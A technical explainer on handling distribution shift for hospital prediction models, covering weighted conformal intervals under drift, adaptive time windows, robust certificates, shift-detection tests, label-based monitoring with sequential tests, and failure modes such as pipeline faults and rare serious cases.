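With equal weights, 91% of errors are within 5 days, so a 90% interval is the prediction plus or minus 5 days. With the weights in the last column, 89.7% of the weighted errors are within 5 days, just short of 90%, so the interval widens to plus or minus 6 days. If next year's patients resemble those of 2024, the first interval will cover 88% of them and the second 93%.

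### How much coverage a shift can cost

Write R for the list of all residuals, including the new case's, and R^i for the same list after the new case and record i trade places. With w̃_i for the scaled weights, Barber and colleagues prove that

lost coverage ≤ Σ w̃_i · TV(R, R^i).

The bound uses the distance between residuals, which is never larger than the distance between the raw data. If the records are independent, the bound is at most

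2 Σ w̃_i · TV(P_i, P_new),

where P_i is the distribution that record i came from and P_new is the new case's. The 2 is there because a trade changes two places in the list.

To prove the bound, we call a residual strange if it is above the threshold set by the whole weighted list. The scaled weights of the strange residuals add up to at most α. We choose a place K in the list at random, with probability equal to its scaled weight, and swap the new case with the record there. Since no record can outweigh the new case, the residual now in place K is strange whenever the interval misses the true value. If swaps did not change the distribution, place K would be strange with probability at most α, because that probability is the expected total weight of the strange places. A swap with record i happens with probability w̃_i and raises the probability that place i is strange by at most TV(R, R^i).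 Adding w̃_i TV(R, R^i) for every record to α gives the bound.

When the data are exchangeable, every distance is zero, so weighting doesn't reduce coverage. When they aren't, the bound doesn't show whether coverage will fall or rise. Intervals based on old errors will be too narrow if the outcome becomes noisier over time, and too wide if it becomes less noisy.

Any loss of coverage adds to the error rate, which matters for strict safety margins. A loss of 0.02 reduces the coverage of a 90% interval only modestly, to 88%, but it reduces the coverage of a 99.9% interval to 97.9%, which means 21 times as many misses.

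### Steady drift and abrupt changes

Suppose the distribution moves by at most e, in total variation distance, from each record to the next. A record j steps old is then at most e · j away from the new case. If its weight is r^j, for a decay factor r below 1, the average age of the weighted records is at most r/(1 − r) steps. Doubling this and multiplying by e gives a loss of at most 2er/(1 − r), which Barber and colleagues round up to

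2e/(1 − r).

If an abrupt change happened k steps ago, the bound is r^k, which is the largest share of the weight that can fall on records from before the change. The bound is the same however large the change was.

Faster decay lowers both bounds but leaves less data. With a long history, the new case's scaled weight is 1 − r, and the past errors have a total weight of r. A 90% interval must therefore reach the 0.9/r quantile of the weighted past errors. Once 1 − r exceeds the allowed error rate, no past error is large enough and the interval is infinite. The effective sample size, the number of equally weighted records that would be about as informative, is (1 + r)/(1 − r).

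| Decay factor r | Lost coverage if e = 0.001 | Lost coverage, abrupt change 50 steps ago | Effective sample size | Percentile of past errors for a 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | No guarantee | 0.95 | 1,999 | 90.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 199 | 90.9 |
| 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 39 | 94.7 |
| 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 21 | 98.9 |
| 0.89 | 0.02 | 0.003 | 17 | Infinite interval |

To guarantee 90% coverage after drift, a team has to aim for more than 90%. With r = 0.95 and e = 0.001, it should aim for 94%, which means using the 98.9th percentile of past errors, estimated from about 39 effective records. With r = 0.99 and the same e, it would have to aim for 110%, which is impossible. The bound implies that a finite interval can have guaranteed coverage of 1 − α only if e is below α²/8, which is 0.00125 per record for 90% coverage.

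Hospitals with many records can meet this condition easily. If a hospital has 10,000 discharges a year and the distribution moves by 0.1 a year, e is 0.00001. A decay factor of 0.999 then lowers coverage by at most 0.02 and leaves an effective sample size of about 2,000.

### The gap between the last record and deployment

The drift bound assumes that the new case arrives one step after the last record, but the hospitals' last records will be three years old. Weighting the records can't correct for drift during those three years, because even the newest record predates them.

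Once the hospitals have computed the half-width, whether the interval contains the true value depends only on the new patient. The probability that it does can differ between 2024 and 2027 by at most the total variation distance between the two years. At 0.1 a year, that distance is up to 0.3. Drift within the old records lowers the guarantee from 90% to 88%, and the gap between 2024 and 2027 lowers it further to 58%. Even an interval wide enough to cover every patient in 2024 would have a guarantee of only 70% in 2027.

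This is a worst case, which assumes the whole shift makes errors larger. Real losses of coverage are likely to be much smaller, and the hospitals can measure some of them. They can build intervals from records up to 2021, check their coverage in 2024, and repeat this for the other three-year gaps, as they did when fitting drift curves to accuracy. That gives an estimate of the loss but no guarantee.

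### Putting a metadata distance into the bound

For differences between places, the hospitals can replace each unknown total variation distance with its upper bound from the earlier inequality, TV ≤ L · ρ, where ρ is the metadata distance. Suppose L is 0.2, each hospital has 1,000 residuals, and hospitals 1 to 4 are at metadata distances of 0.60, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.75 from the fifth. The upper bounds are then 0.12, 0.05, 0.08 and 0.15.

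| Weights for hospitals 1 to 4 | Bound on lost coverage | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.20 | 4,000 |
| 0.2, 1, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.14 | 2,500 |
| 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.10 | 1,000 |

Using only the nearest hospital, hospital 2, gives the lowest bound, and 1,000 records are plenty for a 90% interval. But the interval then depends entirely on the cap being right for that hospital. If hospital 2 has a peculiarity that the metadata don't record, no other hospital's records will dilute it. The bound also includes twice the allowance for differences between environments with the same metadata, and no choice of weights can reduce that amount. For version B of the fifth hospital, the allowance of 0.2 would add 0.4.

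*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues, 2023) offers a rule for choosing weights between these extremes. The rule minimises the bound minus a reward for spreading the weight evenly. The resulting weights fall exponentially with distance, which under steady drift is the same as the decay r^j. The team still has to choose the size of the reward, and the rule requires distances that, as the paper notes, are typically unknown.

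They also extend the guarantee from coverage to any bounded loss that never rises as the prediction set grows. The hospitals could use this to decide which patients to call after discharge, because lowering the risk score that triggers a call never increases readmissions among patients who weren't called. If the hospitals want these missed readmissions to be at most 3% of discharges, the guaranteed upper limit is 3% plus the same weighted sum of distances.

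### Results for electricity and elections

Barber and colleagues tested the weights with full conformal prediction, which refits the model for each candidate value instead of setting records aside. Their first real dataset covers electricity in two Australian states from 1996 to 1999. The model uses each state's price and demand to predict how much power passes between the states. They used a decay factor of 0.99, the same as in their simulations, and aimed for 90% coverage.

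| Method | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 85.2% | 0.565 |
| Weighted residuals | 89.0% | 0.606 |
| Weighted residuals and weighted model fitting | 89.3% | 0.527 |

The unweighted intervals failed mainly in the middle of the period, when the transfers were noisier. When recent records were also given more weight in fitting the model, the model became more accurate, which made the intervals narrower than the unweighted ones. When the researchers shuffled the records to remove any drift, all three methods had coverage of 90% to 91%. In a simulation without drift, the weights made the intervals only about 2% wider.

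The election test is closer to a metadata distance. The model trained on 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone and predicted the change in Democratic vote between 2016 and 2020 in each of the other 1,957. The weights fell exponentially with the difference between two counties' 2016 demographics, at a rate that left an effective sample of 100. Weighting raised coverage from 74.3% to 82.0%, and to 84.0% when the model fitting was also weighted. With a different type of regression, coverage rose from 78.2% to 83.6%.

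The weights recovered between 46% and 62% of the missing coverage, but the intervals still missed about 16% to 18% of counties instead of 10%. Two counties with the same demographics in different regions may have moved differently, and some western counties may have had no close match in the East. A team using a metadata distance this way should expect better coverage, but shouldn't report the target as the coverage it will get.

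Barber and colleagues argue that users probably need only qualitative knowledge of the drift to choose good weights. The electricity result supports this, since a decay factor not tuned to the data brought coverage to within one percentage point of the target. But a numerical guarantee still requires a value for e. With r = 0.99, the loss is at most 0.02 if e is 0.0001 and 0.20 if e is 0.001, and there is no guarantee if e is 0.005, even though the weights and the interval are the same in all three cases. A hospital that only wants better intervals can choose a sensible decay and test it on past years. But if it has to promise a regulator 90% coverage, it needs a defensible limit on the drift, which has to come from the metadata distance.

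Lee, Xu and Xie (2024) instead learn the weights from the residuals in *Kernel-based Optimally Weighted Conformal Time-Series Prediction*. Their method finds stretches of past residuals that resemble the latest ones and gives more weight to the residuals that followed those stretches. The guarantee replaces the limit on drift with the assumption that residuals follow a stable pattern over time and that those far apart in time are almost independent. A lasting rise in the model's errors after a software change would violate this assumption.

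### Choosing a time window without a known drift rate

Instead of fading out old records, a team can use only the most recent ones. A short window gives a noisy estimate, while a long one includes records from a different distribution. Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference under Unknown Temporal Drift*, bound the error in coverage for a window of k records. Apart from constant and logarithmic factors, the bound is

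(k − 1)e + √(α(1 − α)/k) + 1/k.

For a 90% interval with e = 0.001, the formula gives 0.20 for a window of 10 records, 0.11 for 50 and 0.27 for 250. Choosing the best window with the formula requires knowing e, but the window can also be chosen from the data.

Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, start with the latest record and keep doubling the window of recent records until doubling changes the estimates by more than chance could explain. Suppose a hospital wants its current error rate and gets 24.0% from the latest 250 discharges, 23.6% from 500, 23.0% from 1,000 and 19.8% from 2,000. If it allows changes of up to two standard errors, the first two doublings are within the limit. The last changes the estimate by 3.2 percentage points, which exceeds the limit of 2.5, so the hospital uses the latest 1,000 discharges.

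Mazzetto and Upfal prove that their rule does as well as the best window, up to a constant factor, without estimating the drift. They also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. But the constant is large. The proven rule allows changes of four times a cautious bound on the statistical error, so in this example it would have included the older, easier records. For many types of model, the comparison between windows is also hard to compute exactly. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) replaces the fixed bound with one computed from the data, which gives tighter results for categorical data.

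Han, Huang and Wang designed their own rule for prediction intervals:

1. For each candidate window, compute the half-width that covers 90% of its residuals.
2. Check that half-width on every shorter, more recent window. If its coverage there differs from 90% by more than chance would explain, count the excess as drift.
3. Choose the window with the smallest sum of estimated drift and statistical error.

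After an abrupt change, the adaptive window does about as well as if the team had known the date of the change. The researchers tested it on 211,432 apartment sales in Dubai from 2008 to 2023, predicting the logarithm of the price week by week with models trained on four different lengths of history. The adaptive window's coverage was off by an average of 3.1 to 3.4 percentage points. A fixed window of 16 weeks did slightly better, at 3.0 to 3.1, but nobody would have known in advance to choose 16. Using only the latest week gave errors of about 6.3 points, and using all past weeks gave 3.6 to 6.2.

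They also report that the adaptive window beat decay weights, but that comparison looks doubtful. Weights that shrink to a quarter each week should give results close to those from the latest week or two, but the results in their table are almost the same as those from weighting all past weeks equally.

Both rules need labels up to the present. The hospitals could use them to get a good interval for the end of 2024, but the three-year gap would remain.

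### The radius in robust training and certificates

Some methods take the allowed distance, called the radius, as an input. Distributionally robust optimization trains a model to minimize its loss on the worst distribution within that radius of the training distribution. A certificate is an upper limit on the model's loss that holds for every distribution within the radius, usually with a stated probability. For a classifier with an error rate of 20% and a total variation radius of 0.10, the earlier loss bound gives an upper limit of 30% on the error rate.

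Herceg and Antunes (2026), in *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control*, certify controllers, which steer a system such as a vehicle while random disturbances push it off course. Their limit on the expected loss is a sum of three terms:

average training loss + allowance for a limited sample + radius × sensitivity.

Sensitivity is the most the loss can change per unit change in the disturbances. More training data shrinks the second term but does not change the third, which training can reduce by favouring less sensitive controllers.

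In Herceg and Antunes's simulation with shifted disturbances, a certificate with a radius of 0 was too low at every sample size. A certificate with a radius of 0.08 held, and the controller trained with that radius also performed better under the shift. But they had chosen a shift that stayed within the radius, so the experiment shows only that the method works when the radius is large enough. A team with only metadata doesn't know whether its radius is large enough.

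A metadata distance that a team has fitted to one measure of distribution shift also can't serve as the radius for another. Herceg and Antunes use the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If a hospital that recorded stays in whole days starts recording every stay as exactly one hour longer, the Wasserstein distance is one hour but the total variation distance is 1, its maximum. If 1% of patients start to cost a million dollars more, the total variation distance is about 0.01 but the Wasserstein distance is $10,000.

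### What happens when the radius is wrong

A conformal interval can also allow for a total variation radius by raising its target coverage by the same amount. Suppose the length-of-stay model's past errors are within 6 days for 90% of patients, 7 days for 95% and 12 days for 99%, and the true distance to deployment is 0.05.

| Radius | Coverage to aim for | Half-width | Guaranteed coverage in deployment |
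|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 6 days | 85% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 7 days | 90% |
| 0.09 | 99% | 12 days | 94% |
| 0.10 | 100% | Infinite | 100% |

When the radius set from the metadata distance is too small, the intervals look normal, and nobody notices that they cover too few outcomes until labels arrive. A radius that is too large is noticeable immediately because the intervals are too wide for planning beds. For example, a radius of 0.2, which is large enough for version B of the fifth hospital, would make every 90% interval infinite.

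Because the right radius is uncertain, it helps to see how the risk changes with it. Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025) show how to do this in *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* for support vector regression, which fits a band around the data, and for related methods. They train on several slightly altered copies of each record, then bound the probability that a new case, altered in any way within a chosen region, falls outside the band. The region can be larger than the one used in training, and the bound needs no extra test data. A team could therefore train once and report the risk for small, medium and large alterations. The alterations are limited changes to individual cases, so the region is not a total variation radius either.

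### Setting a margin from past hospitals

The hospitals can avoid choosing L or a radius by applying conformal prediction to whole environments. Each past hospital then counts as one record, and its residual is its measured drop minus the drop forecast from the metadata distance.

In the eight-hospital example, the largest such residual was hospital Q's, at 6.8 points, and the next largest was 1.1. If a ninth hospital is exchangeable with these eight, its residual has a 1 in 9 chance of being the largest of the nine. Adding 6.8 points to the forecast therefore gives a margin that should hold about 89% of the time. For a hospital at a distance of 0.25, where the fitted line predicts a drop of 6 points, the margin is 12.8 points. The 89% is approximate because each residual comes from a line fitted to the other seven hospitals.

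This margin already accounts for hidden differences like the one that made Q an exception, at the rate they occurred among the eight hospitals. It doesn't cover a hospital farther from the training data than any of those eight, or changes over the three years to 2027, since all eight drops were measured in 2024. With only the original four hospitals, the largest residual gives an 80% margin. A 90% margin requires at least nine past hospitals, however many patients each one has.

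## Checking and replacing the proxy after deployment

The fifth hospital's first discharge records will arrive within days of its opening in 2027, and the first complete labels about a month later. At each stage, the hospitals can check the metadata distance against new evidence and rely on it less.

### Testing the first unlabelled records

A classifier test shows whether the new inputs differ from the old ones:

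1. Take equal numbers of training records and new records from the same months of the year. Remove fields that give the answer away, such as the date and the hospital's name.
2. On half of these records, train a second classifier to tell new from old.
3. Score it on the other half.

*Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) explains that performance well above chance indicates a detectable shift. With 1,000 records in the scoring half, guessing gives 50% accuracy with a standard error of 1.6 points, so 60% is far too high to be luck.

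The accuracy also gives a lower limit on the total variation distance. If the accuracy is a, the probability that the classifier guesses "new" differs between the two hospitals by 2a − 1, so the distance is at least that large. An accuracy of 60% therefore means a distance of at least 0.20, give or take 0.03. In the earlier example, hospital 2 was 0.25 from the fifth hospital in metadata and L was 0.2, so their total variation distance was supposed to be at most 0.05. If a classifier told their records apart with 60% accuracy, that limit would be wrong. An accuracy near 50% wouldn't prove the limit right, because the classifier may be weak and doesn't use labels, so it could miss a difference.

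For fewer than 100 new records, *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) recommends Detectron, a test for input shifts likely to harm the model. The test assumes that the relation between inputs and labels has not changed.

*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) distinguishes tests on a whole batch from scores for single records. The hospitals need both. A batch test can detect that the share of over-80s has doubled, even though every patient resembles someone in the training data. But it may miss the arrival of a few children, even if each child is unlike anyone in that data.

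The hospitals can score a single record using its embedding, the list of numbers that a network computes to represent it. They measure the distance from each new embedding to the nearest training embedding and compare it with the distances between patients at different training hospitals. Only 5% of the training distances exceed their 95th percentile, so if 15% of the new distances exceed it, the hospital is seeing more unfamiliar patients. For batches, *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) uses maximum mean discrepancy to compare a sliding window of recent embeddings with a fixed reference set. The reference set has to stay fixed because, if it moved with the window, slow drift could go unnoticed.

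None of these tests measures accuracy. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) points out that even a change in the model's predictions does not establish that the model performs worse.

### Estimating accuracy with SEES

To estimate accuracy from the new inputs, the hospitals must assume something about the shift. For example, estimates based on the model's confidence tend to be too high when the relation between inputs and labels changes, according to Solozobov. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) proposes an assumption called sparse joint shift. Under this assumption, the label and a few features may change together in any way, but the other features must keep the same distribution among people who share the same label and the same values of those few features.

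Suppose age group is the feature that shifts, and another input is "yes" for 80% of patients who return and 20% of those who don't, in every age group and at both hospitals. In the training data, a quarter of over-80s returned. At the new hospital, the input is "yes" for 50% of over-80s, so the share r who will return satisfies 0.8r + 0.2(1 − r) = 0.5, which gives r = 50%. If the share of over-80s hasn't changed, each over-80 in the training data who returned gets a weight of 2, and each one who didn't gets 0.67.

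Chen and colleagues' method, SEES, does this without knowing which features have shifted:

1. Search for weights that make the training inputs match the new inputs. The weights may depend only on the label and a small number of features.
2. Average the model's loss over the training records with these weights.
3. Subtract the unweighted average, which gives the estimated change in loss.
4. Report the features on which the weights depend.

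In a test on COVID-19 records, Chen and colleagues raised the share of positive cases from 40% to 80% among older people and to 50% among younger ones. The true accuracy gap was 15.5 points, and SEES estimated 16.7. A method that assumes label shift estimated 26.3, and one that assumes covariate shift estimated 1.6.

SEES's typical error was 1.7 to 3.0 points on real differences between states and years, compared with 2.1 to 5.2 for the two older methods. But one of its two versions did slightly worse than the label-shift method on insurance data. SEES also can't distinguish version A of the fifth hospital from version B, and its estimate for B would be 16 points off.

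### How many labels a five-point fall requires

With labels, the hospital can measure accuracy directly, but using them as they arrive would overrepresent readmissions. A readmission is known on the day it happens, while a patient counts as not readmitted only after 30 days. The hospital should therefore use only discharges more than 30 days old, and take either all of them or a random sample.

If accuracy was p₀ in training and has fallen to p₁, the number of labels needed to detect the fall is about

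n = [ (1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁) ]².

The value 1.645 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm. The value of z is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting the fall and 1.28 for a 90% chance. These results are for a model that was 80% accurate in training.

| Fall in accuracy | Labels for an 80% chance of detection | Labels for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 110 | 160 |
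| 5 points | 420 | 590 |
| 3 points | 1,140 | 1,590 |

With 10,000 discharges a year, the fifth hospital would reach 420 in about 15 days. Allowing for the 30-day window, it could test for a five-point fall about 45 days after opening.

The formula treats the training accuracy as exact. If that figure comes from 10,000 held-out records, the hospital needs about 440 labels instead of 420. If it comes from a sample the same size as the new one, the hospital needs about 860 labels in each. To detect the same fall in accuracy within a group that makes up a fifth of patients, the hospital needs 420 labels from that group, or about 2,100 from patients chosen at random.

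### Tests that stay valid when repeated

The table assumes a single test. A hospital that tests a fresh sample every month at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing has changed. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) shows the problem using simulated surveys in which the true effect was zero. Checking an ordinary test after every 10 respondents greatly increased the false positive rate, while a test designed for repeated checks kept it below 5%. *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026) notes that the usual corrections for multiple tests don't apply directly, because nobody knows in advance how many tests there will be.

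A simple test of this kind keeps a running score that starts at 1. To look for a rise in the error rate from 20% to 25%, the hospital multiplies the score by 0.25/0.20 = 1.25 after each wrong prediction and by 0.75/0.80 = 0.9375 after each right one. If the error rate is still 20%, the average multiplier is

0.2 × 1.25 + 0.8 × 0.9375 = 1.

The score is then like a gambler's money in a fair game, which has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever growing twentyfold. So the hospital can check the score after every patient and raise an alarm if it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

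If the error rate has risen to 25%, the alarm goes off after a little over 400 labels on average, with an 80% chance of going off within about 600. The single test needed 420 labels for the same 80% chance, so being able to check at any time requires roughly 180 more.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, give a more general procedure that allows for uncertainty in the training accuracy:

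1. Compute an upper limit on the error rate in training from held-out labels.
2. Choose a tolerance, the largest increase in error that is acceptable.
3. After each new label, compute a lower limit on the error rate in deployment, using a formula that holds at all times at once.
4. Raise an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit plus the tolerance.

In the simulations, 1,000 held-out labels put the upper limit about 2.5 points above the measured error rate. With a measured rate of 20% and a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm therefore sounds only once the lower limit passes about 27.5%. An alarm shows that accuracy has fallen by more than five points, so a hospital that wants to detect a fall of exactly five points has to set a smaller tolerance.

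Their procedure ignored harmless distribution shifts in a test on corrupted images of handwritten digits. Of the corruptions they tried, only moving the digit within the image consistently harmed the model, although people would probably find the moved digits the easiest to read.

One version of the test allows the error rate to change over time, but it tracks the average since monitoring began. If the error rate is 20% for 5,000 patients and then jumps to 30%, the average after another 1,000 patients is only 21.7%. The remedy is to start a new test at regular intervals and raise an alarm when any test does, but this weakens the guarantee. With a new 5% test every month, Podkopaev and Ramdas can promise only that false alarms are at least 20 months apart on average.

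An alarm may also reflect a general rise in readmissions, as in a flu epidemic, while the model still ranks patients correctly. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, separates a general rise from a failure in ranking for models that predict early mortgage repayment. When interest rates fall, more borrowers refinance and early repayments rise. Xu's test takes each month's number of early repayments as given and uses only which loans were repaid early.

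In records from 2016 to 2025, the overall level of repayments triggered an alarm in January 2018, both for a model retrained every year and for one frozen in 2015. The test for a weak link between scores and repayments never triggered one. A separate rule, which looks for any change in that link, detected in April 2018 that it had weakened for the frozen model. If only the overall level has changed, a team can adjust the predicted probabilities without retraining.

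### The case for statistical monitoring of medical AI

In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. They describe current checks as manual and sporadic, and argue for tests with stated error rates.

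They want separate tests for a change in the data, a fall in performance beyond an agreed amount, and performance below an agreed minimum. The last two can give different results. A model that goes from 92% to 86% accuracy breaks a five-point limit but meets an 85% minimum, while one that goes from 86% to 84% stays within the limit but misses the minimum. Because averages can hide a decline in one group of patients, they also propose testing whether the model's errors have shifted from some kinds of patient to others.

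The main alternative is to keep updating the model as data arrive. Dolin and colleagues object that this needs frequent labels, can make the model follow random noise, and makes it hard for a regulator to tell which version made a decision. These are good reasons to monitor a fixed version. However, theirs is a position paper and reports no hospital trial of the tests. Many of the tests they list, such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, control false alarms only for a single comparison, so a hospital that runs them every month needs a sequential version.

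### Updating the distance and dropping it

Early on, the hospital can combine the metadata forecast with the measured drop, weighting each by the inverse of its squared error. Suppose the eight-hospital group adds a ninth hospital at a distance of 0.25. The forecast is a drop of 6 points, and the group's past forecasts had a typical error of 2.9 points. The first 100 labels show accuracy falling from 80% to 69%, a drop of 11 points with a standard error of 4.6. The combined estimate is 7.4 points. If 1,000 labels show the same drop, the standard error is 1.5 and the estimate becomes 10.0 points. The forecast then has only a fifth of the weight, and the hospital can soon ignore it.

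The distance may still be useful for the next site. The group should add the new hospital to its past environments, refit the line and repeat the test against the baseline. It can also separate the effects of time and place by measuring performance at the old hospitals again in 2027. If they have lost 4 points since 2024 and the new hospital has lost 11, about 7 points of the new hospital's loss are due to the site.

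The group should stop using the distance at once, instead of averaging it with new data, if a drop is clearly larger than the margin (12.8 points in this example) or if a classifier test shows that the total variation distance exceeds its cap. It should also stop if the distance no longer beats the baseline once the new hospital is included.

### Failures that the proxy cannot foresee

| Failure | Sign | Response |
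|---|---|---|
| Abrupt change at almost no metadata distance, such as new coding rules | Inputs or errors jump from one week to the next | Restrict automated use, find the cause, and recalibrate or retrain on records from after the change |
| Wrong or missing metadata | The first records don't fit the description, with 35% of patients over 80 instead of 26%, for example | Correct the field and recompute the distance, and use the largest past drop as the margin until then |
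| A field changes meaning | One field jumps while related fields stay the same | Convert the field to its old definition, or retrain with the new one |
| People respond to the model | Errors change mostly among patients whose predictions led to action | Record every action, and compare with similar patients who got none before retraining |

Fernández-Narro and colleagues studied the records of 2.6 million emergency calls from the Valencia region of Spain and found that the text of the dispatchers' notes changed abruptly at the end of 2014, when the service changed its protocols and storage system. Calls from just before and just after the change came from the same service a few weeks apart, so a distance based on date and place would be close to zero. Models trained only on calls from before the change did worst on later calls. The researchers also found a smaller change in March 2020 and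 have not identified its cause.

A label can change meaning too. In simulated records of diabetes in pregnancy, inconsistent coding gave many patients with low blood glucose a positive diagnosis. The typical inputs of the positive cases changed while those of the negative cases stayed the same, a sign that can only be found with labels.

Responses to the model are harder to recognize because they can make a good model look bad. Suppose it flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would return without a follow-up call, and calls prevent 15 of those returns. Only 25 patients come back, so the model appears to be wrong about 75 instead of 60. A model retrained on these records would predict a lower risk for such patients, and nurses might stop calling them. If the hospital can't call everyone, it can choose at random whom to call among patients near the cutoff, which allows a fair comparison between patients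 who were called and those who weren't.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make the general point in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a system can change the situations it meets even when the rules of its environment stay the same. They also warn that people may adapt to a measure in ways that undermine its purpose. For example, staff might record extra diagnoses to get a patient onto the call list.

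### What records of data processing add

An input shift doesn't show whether the change is in the patients or in the software that prepares their data. If the link to a table of past visits breaks, every patient's count of emergency visits may become 0. The patients then look healthier in the records, although they are as ill as before, and the date and site metadata don't show why.

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) show why the difference matters in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, using a model that predicts which users will leave a music streaming service. They changed the mix of users, simulated a broken link that set activity to zero for half the users, or did both. They then estimated the model's F1 score without labels. The table gives the errors in those estimates, with F1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

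| What changed | Assuming no change | Reweighting old records | Matching new records to old labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of users | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Broken link | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Reweighting works when the people have changed, and matching works when only their recorded data have changed. If its condition doesn't hold, either method does worse than assuming no change.

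Leest and colleagues use records that data systems often keep already, such as whether a link between tables succeeded, how old a stored summary is and which software version produced a field. Their method has five steps:

1. Compare these processing records between the old labelled data and the current data.
2. Reproduce any change on the old data. If the link now fails for 30% of patients, blank out the same fields for 30% of old patients and fill them in as the live system does.
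3. Reweight the old data to match the current population, using only fields that the fault does not affect.
4. Run the model on the altered data and score it against the old labels, which estimates its current performance.
5. Repeat with one fault removed. The difference is the estimated gain from repairing that fault.

On 12 public datasets with missing-data faults, the method's average error in F1 was 2.6 points, compared with 4.0 for reweighting alone and 4.8 for assuming no change. However, assuming no change did slightly better than the method for the F1 score of a loan-default model with the same kind of fault.

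They also followed the streaming model for 12 weeks with five simulated faults and labels that took 37 days to arrive. In week 6, a changed list of payment types mattered most. The link to user profiles also failed for many users that week, but repairing it would have gained little. By week 9, the largest gain came from correcting a change in monetary units. Choosing repairs by the number of records affected could have led the team to start with the wrong fault.

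In week 8, performance fell sharply and the method failed to detect it. The fall occurred in the original data, without the simulated faults, as the share of users leaving nearly doubled. Processing records can reveal a changed pipeline, but not every change in how people behave. The main experiments were also easier than real use, because the researchers gave the method information about which faults were present. When they withheld some of that information, the errors grew.

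The hospitals can add the same records to their metadata distance as fields for the software version, the share of failed links and the age of stored data. Two weeks with the same date range, site and patients would then no longer have a distance of zero if the pipeline changed between them.

### Small distances and rare, serious cases

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that catastrophe does not necessarily become more likely as distributional distance grows. A change confined to rare cases can have grave consequences while average performance stays stable.

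Suppose 0.5% of patients have a condition that is dangerous if the model misses it, and a new treatment raises the model's error rate for them from 20% to 100%. If nothing else changes, the overall error rate rises from 20.0% to 20.4%, and the total variation distance can be as small as 0.004. But if each error on these patients does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, the average harm per patient rises from 0.30 to 0.70, counting an ordinary error as 1. The loss bound still holds, but it is now the distance times 100, the largest possible loss, instead of the distance times 1.

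Random labels are a poor way to find this, since 420 of them would include only about two such patients. The hospital should list the conditions for which an error would be most serious and check every case of them. At the old error rate, the chance of three errors in three cases would be only 0.8%, so a few labels from patients with these conditions can justify an urgent review.
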